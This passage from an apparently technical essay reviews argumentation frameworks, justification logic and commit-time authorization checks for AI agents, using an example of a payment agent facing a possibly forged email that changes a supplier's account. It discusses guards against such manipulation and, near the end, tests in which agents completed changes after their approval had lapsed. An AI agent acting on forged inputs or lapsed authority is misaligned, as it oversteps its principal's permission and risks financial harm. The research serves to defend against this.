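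The weakest-link principle seems sensible for arguments in favour of paying. The last-link principle may be better for arguments against paying, because a company may want even a weak suspicion of fraud to stop a transfer. ASPIC+ allows any ordering, including a mixture of the two, but the company would need to check that its mixture still satisfies the rationality postulates.

### Arguments about what to do

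Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a standard form for practical arguments: in the present circumstances, we should take an action that will bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal and promote a value. For Ana's agent, the argument might be that the invoice matches the order, so it should pay €2,000 to the recorded account. Acme would then have its money, which would settle the debt and promote the value of paying suppliers promptly.

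The scheme comes with a list of critical questions. Each one suggests a way to attack the argument.

| Critical question | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The agent may have compared the invoice with the wrong order |
| Will the action have the expected result? | Acme may have closed the recorded account |
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? | The agent could ask Ana first and still pay today |
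| Does the action have a side effect that harms another value? | The company may pay for two chairs that never arrived |
| Does the action rule out something else worthwhile? | Ana can no longer withhold money until Acme sends the chairs |

The third question leads to H, the argument missing earlier. Going through the list won't find every objection, but it's much better than writing down whatever comes to mind.

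Some disagreements remain even when everyone agrees about the facts. If D and E attack each other, the agent has to choose between protecting the company's money and following Ana's instructions to the letter. Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks handle such choices. In *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021), Andreas Brännström defines such a framework as arguments, attacks between them, a set of values, a function that gives each argument a value, and preferences between the values. An attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's.

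Leave H out for now, and suppose that A and B promote promptness, C and D promote protection, and E promotes obedience.

| Ranking of values | Attack that fails | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience, protection, promptness | D on E | {A, C, E} |
| Protection, obedience, promptness | E on D | {C, D} |

The ranking determines which side wins the dispute, so it should come from Ana or her company rather than from the agent. It should also have no influence on the facts, since valuing obedience more does not change how many chairs arrived. Bench-Capon therefore gives factual arguments a value of their own, which every reasonable audience ranks first.

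### Default reasons

Argumentation frameworks handle defeat well, but the arguments in Dung's frameworks don't show how an agent reached its conclusion. Justification terms do show this, but the basic logic has no way to defeat them. Work on default reasoning combines justification terms with defeat.

John Horty models reasons with default rules, such as "if the invoice matches, pay". When the invoice matches, the rule is *triggered*, and the match is a reason to pay. A stronger triggered rule with the opposite conclusion defeats this rule. The agent looks for a stable set of rules, one that contains exactly the rules that are triggered, undefeated and consistent with the conclusions of the rest. If two opposing rules are equally strong, there can be two stable sets, just as the Nixon example has two preferred extensions.

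Horty also allows rules about rules. One default can support the conclusion that a second outranks a third, or that the agent shouldn't consider some default at all. For example, a policy against relying on emails to change a supplier's account would exclude the default that treats such emails as evidence. Horty's logic has defeat, priorities and reasons for the priorities, which plain justification logic lacks. But a reason in Horty's logic is just a fact, such as the match between the documents, with no term that shows how the agent established it.

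Pandžić keeps the terms. Let N be "an email in Acme's name gives a new account", R "the supplier record gives the old account", and U "Acme has never used this email address". As before, c is "Acme now banks at the new account", e stands for the email and b for the supplier record. Let l be the mail log, and let u, v and w now stand for rules of thumb. Writing ⇒ for a default step, the agent has:

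1. e:N ⇒ [u·e]:c
2. b:R ⇒ [v·b]:¬c
3. l:U ⇒ [w·l]:¬(u:(N → c))

Under the first rule, u·e is a defeasible reason for c if e is a reason for N and it is consistent to assume that u·e is a reason for c. The second rule rebuts the first, and the third undercuts it by ruling out that u connects the email with a change of account.

If the agent has only the first two rules, applying either one makes the other inconsistent, so there are two extensions, one in which the account has changed and one in which it hasn't. In the basic logic, the same two documents combined into a reason for every statement. When the agent checks the mail log, the third rule defeats the first, and the only remaining preferred extension is one in which the account is unchanged.

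Pandžić builds on a logic with factivity, where a false statement can't have a reason. This logic can still handle forged documents because the agent starts only from facts about which documents it has. N is true even if the email is a forgery. The agent adds c, the claim that might be false, through a default rule.

In plain justification logic, the agent would need u:(N → c) as a premise to derive [u·e]:c. In Pandžić's logic, the agent relies on the connection between N and c only until something defeats it, and the u in the term records this reliance. An auditor can also ask what supports u. It might be the assumption that no such email would have arrived if Acme had kept its old account. Writing this assumption down makes its weakness obvious, since thieves send such emails too.

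Pandžić also gives up the sum axiom where reasons conflict, so the agent can't add a defeater to a reason and still keep the conclusion that the reason supported. *Structured argumentation dynamics*, also by Pandžić, adds undermining attacks, so the logic covers all three kinds of attack in ASPIC+. Of the approaches considered here, this one seems closest to what an auditor needs, because a single formula shows both the sources of a conclusion and the rule of thumb it depended on.

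### Beliefs that survive attack

In the basic evidence models, the email and the supplier record conflict, but neither has priority over the other. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures*, by Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada, adds a direction to such conflicts. An argument here is a set of worlds that the agent can construct from its evidence. If two arguments have no world in common, at least one attacks the other. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world of some argument in the grounded extension.

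If every attack goes both ways, the agent believes the same things as under the rule based on dense open sets, so it has no belief about Acme's account. If arguments based on the supplier record attack those based on the email, but not vice versa, the agent believes that the account is unchanged.

This helps with the phone call to Acme, which had no effect on the basic evidence model. The company can now respond to the call by removing the email's attacks on the record, but the model doesn't store the reason for the removal, so the auditor would have to look for it elsewhere.

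Someone can also hold beliefs of this kind without believing what they jointly imply. In the paper's example, a zoo has a new animal, and Tom's colleagues variously tell him it's a penguin, a pterosaur or a bat. Two colleagues he trusts more tell him that it can fly and that it isn't a mammal, and he believes both statements. Of the three animals, only the pterosaur fits both, but Tom doesn't believe it's a pterosaur, because he can't rule out the argument that it must be one of the other two.

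Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada argue that Tom isn't irrational. He can combine the evidence, but he has no good argument for the combination. The same happens with probability, where two statements can each be more likely than not while their conjunction is unlikely. Belief as a probability above one half is a special case of their model, in which an argument attacks any conflicting argument that is no more probable than itself.

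An agent might believe that an invoice is genuine and believe that the account is correct without believing that both are true. If a payment has several conditions, a payment service should therefore require one accepted argument that all of them hold, rather than check them one at a time.

Like the other evidence models, this one has a rule for conflicting sources, which plain justification logic lacks, but no justification terms.

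### Can you get any answer you want?

People can choose the attacks and preferences to fit the answer they already want. For example, they can make the agent pay €2,000 by leaving out H and the attack from D on E, or make it pay nothing by ranking protection first. They can get almost any argument into the grounded extension by inventing a reply to each of its attackers, provided nothing attacks those replies. ASPIC+ doesn't prevent this, since it lets the user choose both the rules and the preferences. Dung concedes that nobody can formally prove his theory correct, and supports it with examples instead.

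I think this objection is right about the limits of the mathematics, since no theorem shows that a short delivery outweighs the wording of Ana's request. But any method of weighing reasons depends on judgements like this, and a framework at least makes them explicit. An auditor who disagrees with the agent about D and E can point to one attack and look for evidence about it, such as what Ana did the last time a delivery was short.

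Deriving the attacks from the arguments' contents also makes manipulation harder. To make D attack E in ASPIC+, you need a rule that leads from the short delivery to a conclusion that contradicts part of E, and that rule will then apply to other invoices. Pandžić proves that some cycles of attacks that can be drawn can't come from any default theory in justification logic.

The company can also settle its preferences before it sees the case. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe a robot for elderly care that learns its preferences from the judgements of ethicists. The ethicists compare two actions at a time and judge which is better. Each action has scores for how much it satisfies or violates duties such as minimising harm to the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. A program then learns a general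 rule that ranks one action above another if the differences between their scores reach certain minimums. The rule must agree with every judgement. The robot uses it to rank its options, and Liao and colleagues use argumentation to justify the robot's choice.

Ana's company could ask its accountants to judge pairs of actions from old invoices in the same way. This would stop anyone from adjusting the preferences to suit today's payment, but the preferences could still be wrong. The ethicists agreed on their cases, while accountants may disagree about an invoice with two missing chairs. Several rules might also fit all the old cases but give different answers for the new one.

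The last safeguard is to try every reasonable choice and see whether the verdict changes. With H included, two attacks are in doubt: D's on E, and A's on H, which would rest on Ana having wanted the invoice paid today.

| Does D attack E? | Does A attack H? | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | {C, E, H} |
| Yes | No | {C, H} |
| No | Yes | {C, E} |
| Yes | Yes | {C} |

None of these extensions contains either payment, so adjusting these two attacks can't make the agent pay now. Someone who wants that result would have to remove H or find a good reply to it. An auditor should therefore worry most about missing arguments, especially if the agent's own language model decides which arguments to include.

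## Using argumentation frameworks with language models

Nobody can write an argumentation framework by hand for every invoice, so researchers have started to have language models write them. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the existing systems into four stages:

1. A language model writes arguments and labels which ones attack or support which.
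2. A model or a fixed rule gives each argument a strength, or ranks conflicting arguments.
3. A formal semantics computes which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is after the others have affected it.
4. A rule or another model turns the result into a decision.

The third stage is ordinary computation that anyone can repeat. The first two usually depend on a model's judgement.

### Support, attack and strength

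Most of these systems use *quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks*, which extend Dung's frameworks of arguments and attacks with a support relation and a base score for each argument. The base score, between 0 and 1, is the argument's strength before the other arguments are taken into account. A *gradual semantics* is a rule for computing each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

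The semantics that researchers use most in the work below is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines an argument's supporters into one number, s. If their strengths are v₁, …, vₙ, then

s = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and s is 0 if there are no supporters. The attackers combine into a in the same way. An argument with base score b then has this final strength:

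- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is at least a
- b − b(a − s), if a is greater than s

For the invoice, suppose a model produces three arguments:

- A: Pay €2,000 to the recorded account. (Base score 0.5)
- M: The invoice matches the order. (0.9, supports A)
- H: Hold the payment and ask Ana, because the account is in doubt. (0.6, attacks A)

Nothing attacks or supports M or H, so they keep their base scores. The support for A exceeds the attack by 0.3, so A's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the agent pays.

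This is the wrong answer. Dung's grounded extension avoids it because a single unanswered attack from H excludes A. Under DF-QuAD, H stops the payment only if its strength is above 0.9. The match between the invoice and the order compensates for doubt about the account, even though it has no bearing on where Acme banks. Gradual semantics treats every attack as something to outweigh, which suits competing pro tanto reasons but not defeaters that remove a reason's support. A company could reduce the danger by requiring a strength of, say, 0.9 before the agent pays, but the agent would then hold many ordinary payments as well as this one.

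### Do the arguments improve the answers?

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLMs, the best-known system of this kind. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and optionally one for and one against each of those arguments. The same model scores the arguments, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

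They tested it on three sets of 500 claims, about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Half the claims in each set are true, so guessing scores about 50%. The claim itself started either with a neutral score of 0.5 or with the model's own estimate that it is true. These are the results with one supporter and one attacker:

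| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

With a neutral start, the verdict depends entirely on the generated arguments and is less accurate than the model's direct answer. With an estimated start, accuracy is within two points of using the model's confidence alone. The arguments therefore add little accuracy here, and most of the verdict's reliability comes from the model's initial estimate of the claim. Freedman and colleagues fairly describe the system as performing comparably to the alternatives while being easier to explain and correct.

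*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, in which several copies of a model act as a panel of experts and each proposes an answer. The experts then write arguments for and against the answers, criticise each other's arguments and reply to the criticisms. A coordinating model scores every argument, and the system chooses the answer with the greatest final strength. Jin and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks with three GPT-4o mini experts, and compared it with a single answer and a majority vote among three, each with two different prompts.

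They also counted how often the argument graph changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the reverse. We can use these counts to work out how accurate ARGORA would have been if it had ignored the arguments and chosen the answer with the highest base score.

| Benchmark | Best baseline | ARGORA, base scores only | ARGORA, after the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
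| MedQA (medicine) | 82.2% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.6% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 63.2% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 54.8% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

ARGORA's largest gain over the baselines was on TruthfulQA, and it came almost entirely from how ARGORA generates and scores the initial answers. On MMLU-Pro and the murder mysteries, nearly all of the gain came from the arguments. Across all 2,454 questions, the graph corrected 84 answers and made 56 correct ones wrong, a net improvement of about one percentage point. Only the MedQA result was statistically significant on its own.

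Even this point isn't due only to the semantics, because extra model calls produced the supporting and attacking arguments. The majority vote matches ARGORA only in the number of experts, though Jin and colleagues describe it as matched for computation. ARGORA also uses computation for the criticisms, the replies and a score for every argument.

The pattern changed with five experts running GPT-5-mini, a stronger model. On team allocation, the graph corrected 17 wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, but on GPQA Diamond it corrected 9 and made 14 wrong.

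Han and colleagues separate the effect of the semantics from the effect of the extra model calls much better. They used six collections of debates and discussions, including US Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, with 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes. In their system, Qnt-Arg, a model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each actual speaker. It gives one score to each argument and another to how well that argument supports or attacks its target. A second model, built to return probabilities rather than text, provides the starting score for the claim. Han and colleagues then gave the same stored arguments to a language model and asked it to judge instead.

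| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, asked directly | 74.4% |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Probability model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| Language model reads the generated arguments | 73.9% |
| Language model reads the arguments, their relations and all the scores | 75.1% |
| Qnt-Arg, with DF-QuAD | 78.4% |

Given the same arguments and scores, DF-QuAD does 3.3 points better than a language model, which is the clearest evidence that the formal semantics itself is useful. But the language model, which was given the whole graph including the probability model's score, did worse than the probability model alone, so part of DF-QuAD's advantage is that it makes better use of a good starting score. The full method gains 1.4 points, or about 31 questions, over the probability model alone.

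ArgLLMs scored only 64.6% on these debates with the same depth of argument. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Han and colleagues gave ArgLLMs a neutral starting score. When they also gave Qnt-Arg a neutral start and merged its two kinds of score, it reached 72.4%. The remaining gap of nearly eight points probably comes mostly from Qnt-Arg using what the speakers said, while ArgLLMs asks a model for one argument on each side. For Ana, this suggests building arguments from the email, the delivery note and the supplier record rather than from a general request for pros and cons.

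Argumentation helped most when the probability model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 wrong answers but made 33 correct ones wrong. A company might use argumentation only in doubtful cases, but a good forgery can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

Han and colleagues instead use Dung's grounded semantics to check facts against retrieved documents. When two documents conflict, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. A language model then receives all the documents, their scores and a list of which ones the semantics accepts. On CONFACT, a set of questions with conflicting web sources, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Credibility scores alone gave 78.5%, and the list of accepted documents alone gave 76.7%. In 73% of cases the semantics accepted every document, so the list couldn't be used to distinguish between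 them. The method also handles ties awkwardly, because if the email and the supplier record get equal credibility, neither attacks the other and the semantics can accept both.

### Changing one argument

If these systems are only slightly more accurate than asking a model directly, the main reason to use them is *contestability*. A person who disagrees with a verdict can change a particular argument and see what difference it makes.

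Suppose Ana sees that her agent is about to pay and thinks 0.6 is far too low for H. She raises it to 0.95. The attack on A now exceeds the support by 0.05, so A's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the agent holds the payment. An auditor can later see which number she changed and repeat the calculation, whereas if she had argued with a chatbot, it might have agreed for reasons nobody could check.

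Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of an argument against the claim never increases it. They prove the same for adding arguments. (An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an attack on an attacker counts in the claim's favour.) These changes may leave the claim's strength the same. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, for instance, adding another has no effect. In one of their examples, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the verdict from false to true.

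*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns this into a web application. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add supporting and attacking arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The application handles only yes-or-no decisions and one user at a time, and the paper doesn't test whether people's corrections improve the decisions.

ARGORA can find the arguments worth contesting by deleting the link from one argument to the rest of the graph, recomputing the strengths and checking whether a different answer wins. If removing M alone would stop a payment, Ana knows to check the match first. If no single deletion changes the result, the decision is at least robust to an error in any one argument the model wrote.

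Correcting one invoice doesn't help with the next if the model writes new arguments each time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a test of ArgEval, which builds reusable arguments instead. The researchers tested it on treatments for a type of brain tumour, using arguments built from clinical guidelines, each with conditions that determine which patients it applies to. After looking at a single patient's case, they corrected several scores and two descriptions. Agreement with the correct recommendations across all 360 simulated patients and nine treatments rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as asking the underlying model directly.

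Ana's company could build reusable arguments from its payment policy in the same way, so that raising H's score once would affect every later invoice with a disputed account. A mistake in those arguments would affect just as many invoices. The eight versions of ArgEval that used the same language model ranged from 44% to 85% agreement before any corrections, depending on choices such as the depth of the graph and whether the model scored each treatment in advance.

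### Missing arguments and invented numbers

Ana can easily contest a bad score for H, but only if the model has written H. If it writes just A and M, A's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the payment looks even safer than before. ArgLLMs make omissions likely because they allow only one attacker for each argument, and the model might use that one for the missing chairs. Extra experts help only if they notice different things. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ARGORA can't guarantee a correct answer when all its experts share a false belief. Experts that are copies of one model reading the same forged email will probably often share one.

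There is some evidence that a panel of experts finds more inconsistencies than a single model. Jin and colleagues gave several systems a fabricated report of a ransomware attack with four planted inconsistencies. ARGORA, with three experts based on the small model Qwen3-14B, found all four and classified the report as fabricated. A single copy of Qwen3-14B found none and classified it as real, as did the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. This experiment is the closest to spotting Ana's forged email, but it used only one report and doesn't show whether the argumentation semantics contributed anything beyond the extra discussion.

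The scores are also hard to defend. The definition of a framework doesn't determine whether H should have 0.6 or 0.95. Jin and colleagues found that models tend to give extreme scores, and scores above 0.8 regardless of quality, so they tell the model to treat 0.5 as normal and forbid 0 and 1. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of scoring arguments in ArgLLMs. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, with a neutral start, asking the model for a number gave 74.8% accuracy. A more complicated method, based on how much ten sampled responses differ, gave 51.2%, which is hardly better than guessing. Asking for a number was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 configurations. These results support asking for a number over the other methods tested, but they don't show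 that a score of 0.6 has a precise meaning.

Repetition can change a verdict too. DF-QuAD combines attackers as if they were independent, as Dempster's rule does with sources. If the model words H in three ways and gives each a score of 0.6, the combined attack is 0.936, which is enough to stop the payment. Three versions of M would have the opposite effect. ARGORA therefore discards arguments too similar to ones it already has, but this might miss two differently worded arguments that depend on the same email.

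Different gradual semantics can lead to different verdicts on the same graph. The quadratic energy semantics computes a value E by adding up the supporters' strengths and subtracting the attackers'. An argument then moves the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way from its base score to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative. Suppose M has a strength of only 0.6, a second supporter ("Acme is a known supplier") also has 0.6, and H has 0.9.

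| Semantics | Support | Attack | Strength of A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.47 | Hold |
| Quadratic energy | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Pay |

The choice of semantics affects accuracy. ARGORA scored 45.0% on GPQA Diamond with DF-QuAD and 48.0% with quadratic energy, using the same arguments. Other semantics did best on other benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues could tell which was best only by checking the correct answers. As with preferences between arguments, a company should choose its semantics and threshold in advance.

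### Tests on actions

All these trials concern whether a claim is true, who won a debate, which answer is correct or which treatment suits a patient. No published trial appears to have tested whether an argumentation framework can be used to determine if an agent's action fits what its principal asked. The results above are therefore only indirect evidence about Ana's case, where the arguments also have to cover what she meant and what she would want if she knew about the email.

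Some work comes close to this. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe agents that propose labels for industrial data and argue about the disputed ones. A human reviewer can reject, change or add arguments before the system saves anything, and the system records each change. Ana could review payments in the same way. But their worked example is synthetic, and they chose its scores to illustrate the method. In the software they build on, the agent that writes an argument also scores it. Their formula gives an isolated argument a strength between 0.50 and 0.73 whatever its base score, so deleting a bad argument can have much more effect than lowering its score. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses quantitative bipolar frameworks to settle conflicts between users' preferences. These conflicts resemble the one between Ana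 and the finance director, but the paper doesn't test whether an action was within a request.

Other researchers do test actions, but without argumentation. In Li and colleagues' ToolFence, a reviewing model judges actions directly against the request. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks agents' proposed actions, such as refunds, against formal policies.

Researchers could fairly easily combine the two kinds of experiment. They could generate arguments once for each proposed action in AgentDojo's tasks and attacks, then compare a model given no arguments, a model given the arguments, and a formal semantics that computes the verdict from them, as Han and colleagues did for debates. They would need to count wrongly approved payments separately from unnecessary questions to Ana, because a single accuracy figure weights both mistakes equally.

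## Checking the warrant when the agent acts

Suppose Ana's agent asks her about the invoice, and at 9:30 she replies that the recorded account is right and that the agent should pay in full. The agent now has good reason to pay €2,000 and schedules the payment for noon. But at 11:00, either Ana withdraws her request or Acme replaces the invoice with one for 38 chairs at €1,900, which doesn't match the order.

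Justification logic doesn't represent either change. The formula [r·((k·x)·y)]:p still follows from its premises, because whether it follows doesn't depend on the time. But one of those premises is out of date by noon, so a proof from 9:30 doesn't show that the payment is warranted when the agent makes it. A language model may use the outdated premise anyway, because its context (the text it works from) still contains the message "the invoice matches".

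### A passport application that was ready

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, study this problem using the example of Oma, who is renewing her passport with an agent's help. The agent checks her draft and records a message that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message is still true of the old draft, but it is not evidence that the new one is ready. Alglave and Cousot define *justified reliance*, the conditions under which a system may rely on a message and act on it.

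Their semantics has three knowledge bases, each a set of facts with rules for deriving more:

- *Universal* knowledge is what the application accepts as true about its domain, such as what makes an invoice match an order. The running system needn't have access to it.
- *Source-derived* knowledge is what follows from the selected documents.
- *Effective* knowledge is what follows from the messages in the current context.

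In each base, a claim and its negation can be derivable independently, which gives four statuses:

| Is the claim derivable? | Is its negation derivable? | Status | Example from the invoice documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Justified only | The order is for 40 chairs |
| No | Yes | Refuted only | The order is for 50 chairs |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Acme has changed its account |
| No | No | Neither | Acme will send two more chairs |

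Unlike in basic justification logic, a conflict over the account therefore doesn't make every other claim derivable unless somebody adds a rule to that effect.

A claim is *reliable* if a message asserts it and four conditions hold: the message is "justified only" in the effective base, the source item it refers to is "justified only" in the source-derived base, the claim is "justified only" in the universal base, and the source item supports that particular claim. With both the email and the supplier record selected, the claim that Acme still uses the recorded account isn't reliable, so a policy that required this claim to be reliable would stop the agent from paying.

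The source-derived base contains only the sources recorded for the proposed action, so an agent that listed the supplier record and left out the email would meet that condition. The payment would then fail only if the company's universal knowledge or another check took account of the email.

### Five checks before a payment

The system keeps a log of events. Before it carries out an action, a safeguard applies five checks, and the action has to pass all of them:

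1. *Validity.* The policy can interpret the situation and the log, and every claim the action's message asserts is reliable.
2. *Required claims.* Every claim that the policy requires at this point is reliable.
3. *Current witnesses.* A witness is an earlier event that established a claim. Every claim that needs a witness must have one that no later event has invalidated.
4. *Authority.* The log contains every approval that the policy requires.
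5. *Actuation.* The change to the world is the one that the recorded action produces, and the policy permits it.

Oma's first draft has a passed picture check, a completed form and her confirmation, so the safeguard lets the agent mark it ready. After her edit, the form check is out of date and nobody has confirmed the new draft, so the safeguard stops the agent from marking it ready. In another part of the example, a neural network can return two messages from the same context, one saying that the first draft is ready and the other saying that the second is. The safeguard accepts the first and rejects the second because no source supports it.

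For Ana's invoice, the result depends on which rules the company has written:

| What happens before noon | Check that can stop the payment | Rule that the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acme replaces the invoice, and the agent logs it | Current witnesses | A new invoice invalidates the comparison with the old one |
| Acme replaces the invoice on its website, and nobody logs it | Actuation | The payment must be for the invoice now in force |
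| Ana withdraws her request | Current witnesses | Payment needs a current request, and a withdrawal invalidates the old one |
| Another email disputes the account | Current witnesses | Payment needs a current confirmation of the account, and a dispute invalidates the old one |

The authority check doesn't stop the payment when Ana withdraws her approval, because it only tests whether the approval is in the log, and it still is. The company could instead require a new approval after any withdrawal.

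The last row shows how this approach can deal with defeaters. Its rules are monotonic, and Alglave and Cousot deliberately leave out attacks between arguments, so a new email can't remove a conclusion, but it can make the evidence for it stale. If the agent then calls Acme on the recorded number, the call is a new witness and the payment can go ahead. This is better than the basic evidence models, where the same call had no effect. However, the company has to decide in advance which events invalidate which evidence, so the approach misses any defeater that nobody anticipated.

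### What the guard has to see

Suppose Acme replaces the invoice on its website without telling anyone. The company's log is the same whether or not this has happened, so a guard that reads only the log must either allow the payment in both cases or refuse it in both.

Alglave and Cousot turn this into a theorem. A guard is *sound* if it never accepts an action that fails any of the five checks. Given a set of possible worlds, the most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if the action passes in every world that would produce what the guard observes. A guard can accept exactly the acceptable actions if and only if no two worlds that look the same to it require different decisions. Adding possible worlds can make the most permissive sound guard stricter but never more permissive.

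The guard may also be unable to give a true reason for refusing. If it can't determine whether the invoice has changed, refusing is safe, but it can't tell Ana that Acme has replaced the invoice. It can only report a reason that holds in every world consistent with its information.

The payment service has to check Acme's website again or get a notification from it, because further reasoning about the log won't help here. Deciding whether a guard could tell acceptable cases from unacceptable ones using at most k services is NP-complete, even if each service gives only a yes-or-no reading. This hardly matters for a company with a handful of systems, because someone can try every combination.

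Another theorem extends the result from one action to a whole run. Every action by the system obeys the policy if the guard accepts only what passes the checks, passing the checks implies permission under the policy, and the event records match what the components did. The theorem doesn't cover what people outside the system do, and a guard that refused everything would satisfy it.

### When a summary loses too much

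Agents often summarise their records to save space, which can merge claims that were separate. Suppose a company has two rules:

- If an invoice has arrived, it is on file.
- If someone has compared an invoice with the order and found no difference, it matches.

If the software stores "on file" and "compared without differences" as the single status "processed", every invoice that arrives counts as matching. Alglave and Cousot give a similar example in which merging a candidate picture with a checked one makes any picture count as usable. Merging can also create a contradiction if one of the merged claims was justified and the other refuted.

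They prove exactly when merging is safe. To guarantee that the merged rules never yield a new kind of conclusion, every rule must meet one condition. When each of its premises is replaced with any claim that the software treats as the same, the original rules must still lead to something that the software treats as the same as the rule's conclusion. This condition can be stricter than necessary, because an application usually depends on only a few claims. For any finite set of rules and any list of claims whose status must stay exact, there is a single coarsest safe merging, which contains every merge that the application permits and that preserves those statuses.

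A computer can find this merging in polynomial time if every rule has at most one premise. With two premises per rule, deciding whether even one merge is safe is coNP-complete, meaning that a counterexample is quick to check but may be very hard to find. Ana's comparison rule already has two premises, the content of the invoice and the content of the order. The general method tries every combination of facts. Ten claims and their negations give about a million combinations, which is manageable, but thirty claims give far too many to try.

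### What the company has to supply

The semantics calculates a verdict from inputs that it doesn't check. The company has to provide:

- *Knowledge and sources:* the accepted facts and rules, the documents, the facts extracted from them, and the claims that the software may merge.
- *Representation:* what each message means and asserts, which sources support which claims, and which messages go into the context.
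- *The world:* what the services can observe, what each action changes, and what may change without the system.
- *The policy:* which claims, witnesses and approvals an action needs, what invalidates a witness, and which actions the policy permits.

If the company isn't sure of its universal knowledge, it can supply a lower and an upper bound. The claim then passes if the lower bound yields it and the upper bound doesn't yield its negation. Somebody still has to defend both bounds.

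Alglave and Cousot also built a software library for these checks and tried it on eight constructed cases, three valid and five invalid. The full test, which also includes separate checks on the order of events, permissions and records, classified all eight correctly. Checking permissions and records alone caught only one of the five invalid cases. With any one of the five acceptance checks removed, the rest still caught every invalid case, so the trial doesn't show that all five are necessary. The main check took a median of 93 microseconds on a log of 304 events, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. These trials didn't use a language model.

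### One complete justification for one exact payment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, did test language models. The paper proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires a complete and current justification at the moment when an action takes effect. For Ana's payment, a justification would contain:

- a grant, which is her approval and must still be in force
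- premises, such as the current version of the invoice
- dependencies, such as an answer to the question about the account
- a binding to the exact amount, account and invoice
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled this run of the agent

All these parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose Ana approves version 1 of the invoice and Acme then replaces it with version 2. The finance director approves version 2 but later withdraws that approval. Ana's approval is still in force, and the director's approval was for the current version, so a service that checked these two facts separately would pay, even though no approval in force covers version 2. In symbols, commit-time authorization requires ∃J ∀s (some justification J satisfies every condition s), whereas the faulty service checks only ∀s ∃J. Basic justification logic does not prevent this mixing, because its application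 rule can combine any reason for A → B with any reason for A.

One complete justification is enough, even if others have lapsed. If the director had separately approved the same payment, it could go ahead after Ana withdrew her approval. That is sensible when either has the authority to approve it. But an order from the director *not* to pay would have no effect on Ana's approval unless the policy included "nobody has put a hold on this payment" as a premise. Like the rules about stale evidence, such a premise covers only objections that somebody has anticipated.

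The check and the payment also have to happen in a single step, or Ana could withdraw her approval in between. This is difficult if her company records approvals and the bank moves the money. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is accurate to within ε, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the company issues the reservation, even if Ana withdraws her approval immediately. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before the payment goes through. In tests on cloud machines with sixteen client processes working on separate records, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all of them within one second. One second seems reasonable for paying invoices.

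### What agents do when approval changes

Santos-Grueiro ran five models on 18 tasks, such as updating records and publishing files, with 288 runs per model. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In many runs, the approval or one of those conditions changed partway through. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs without protection ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised. The counts for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs in which its provider refused a request.

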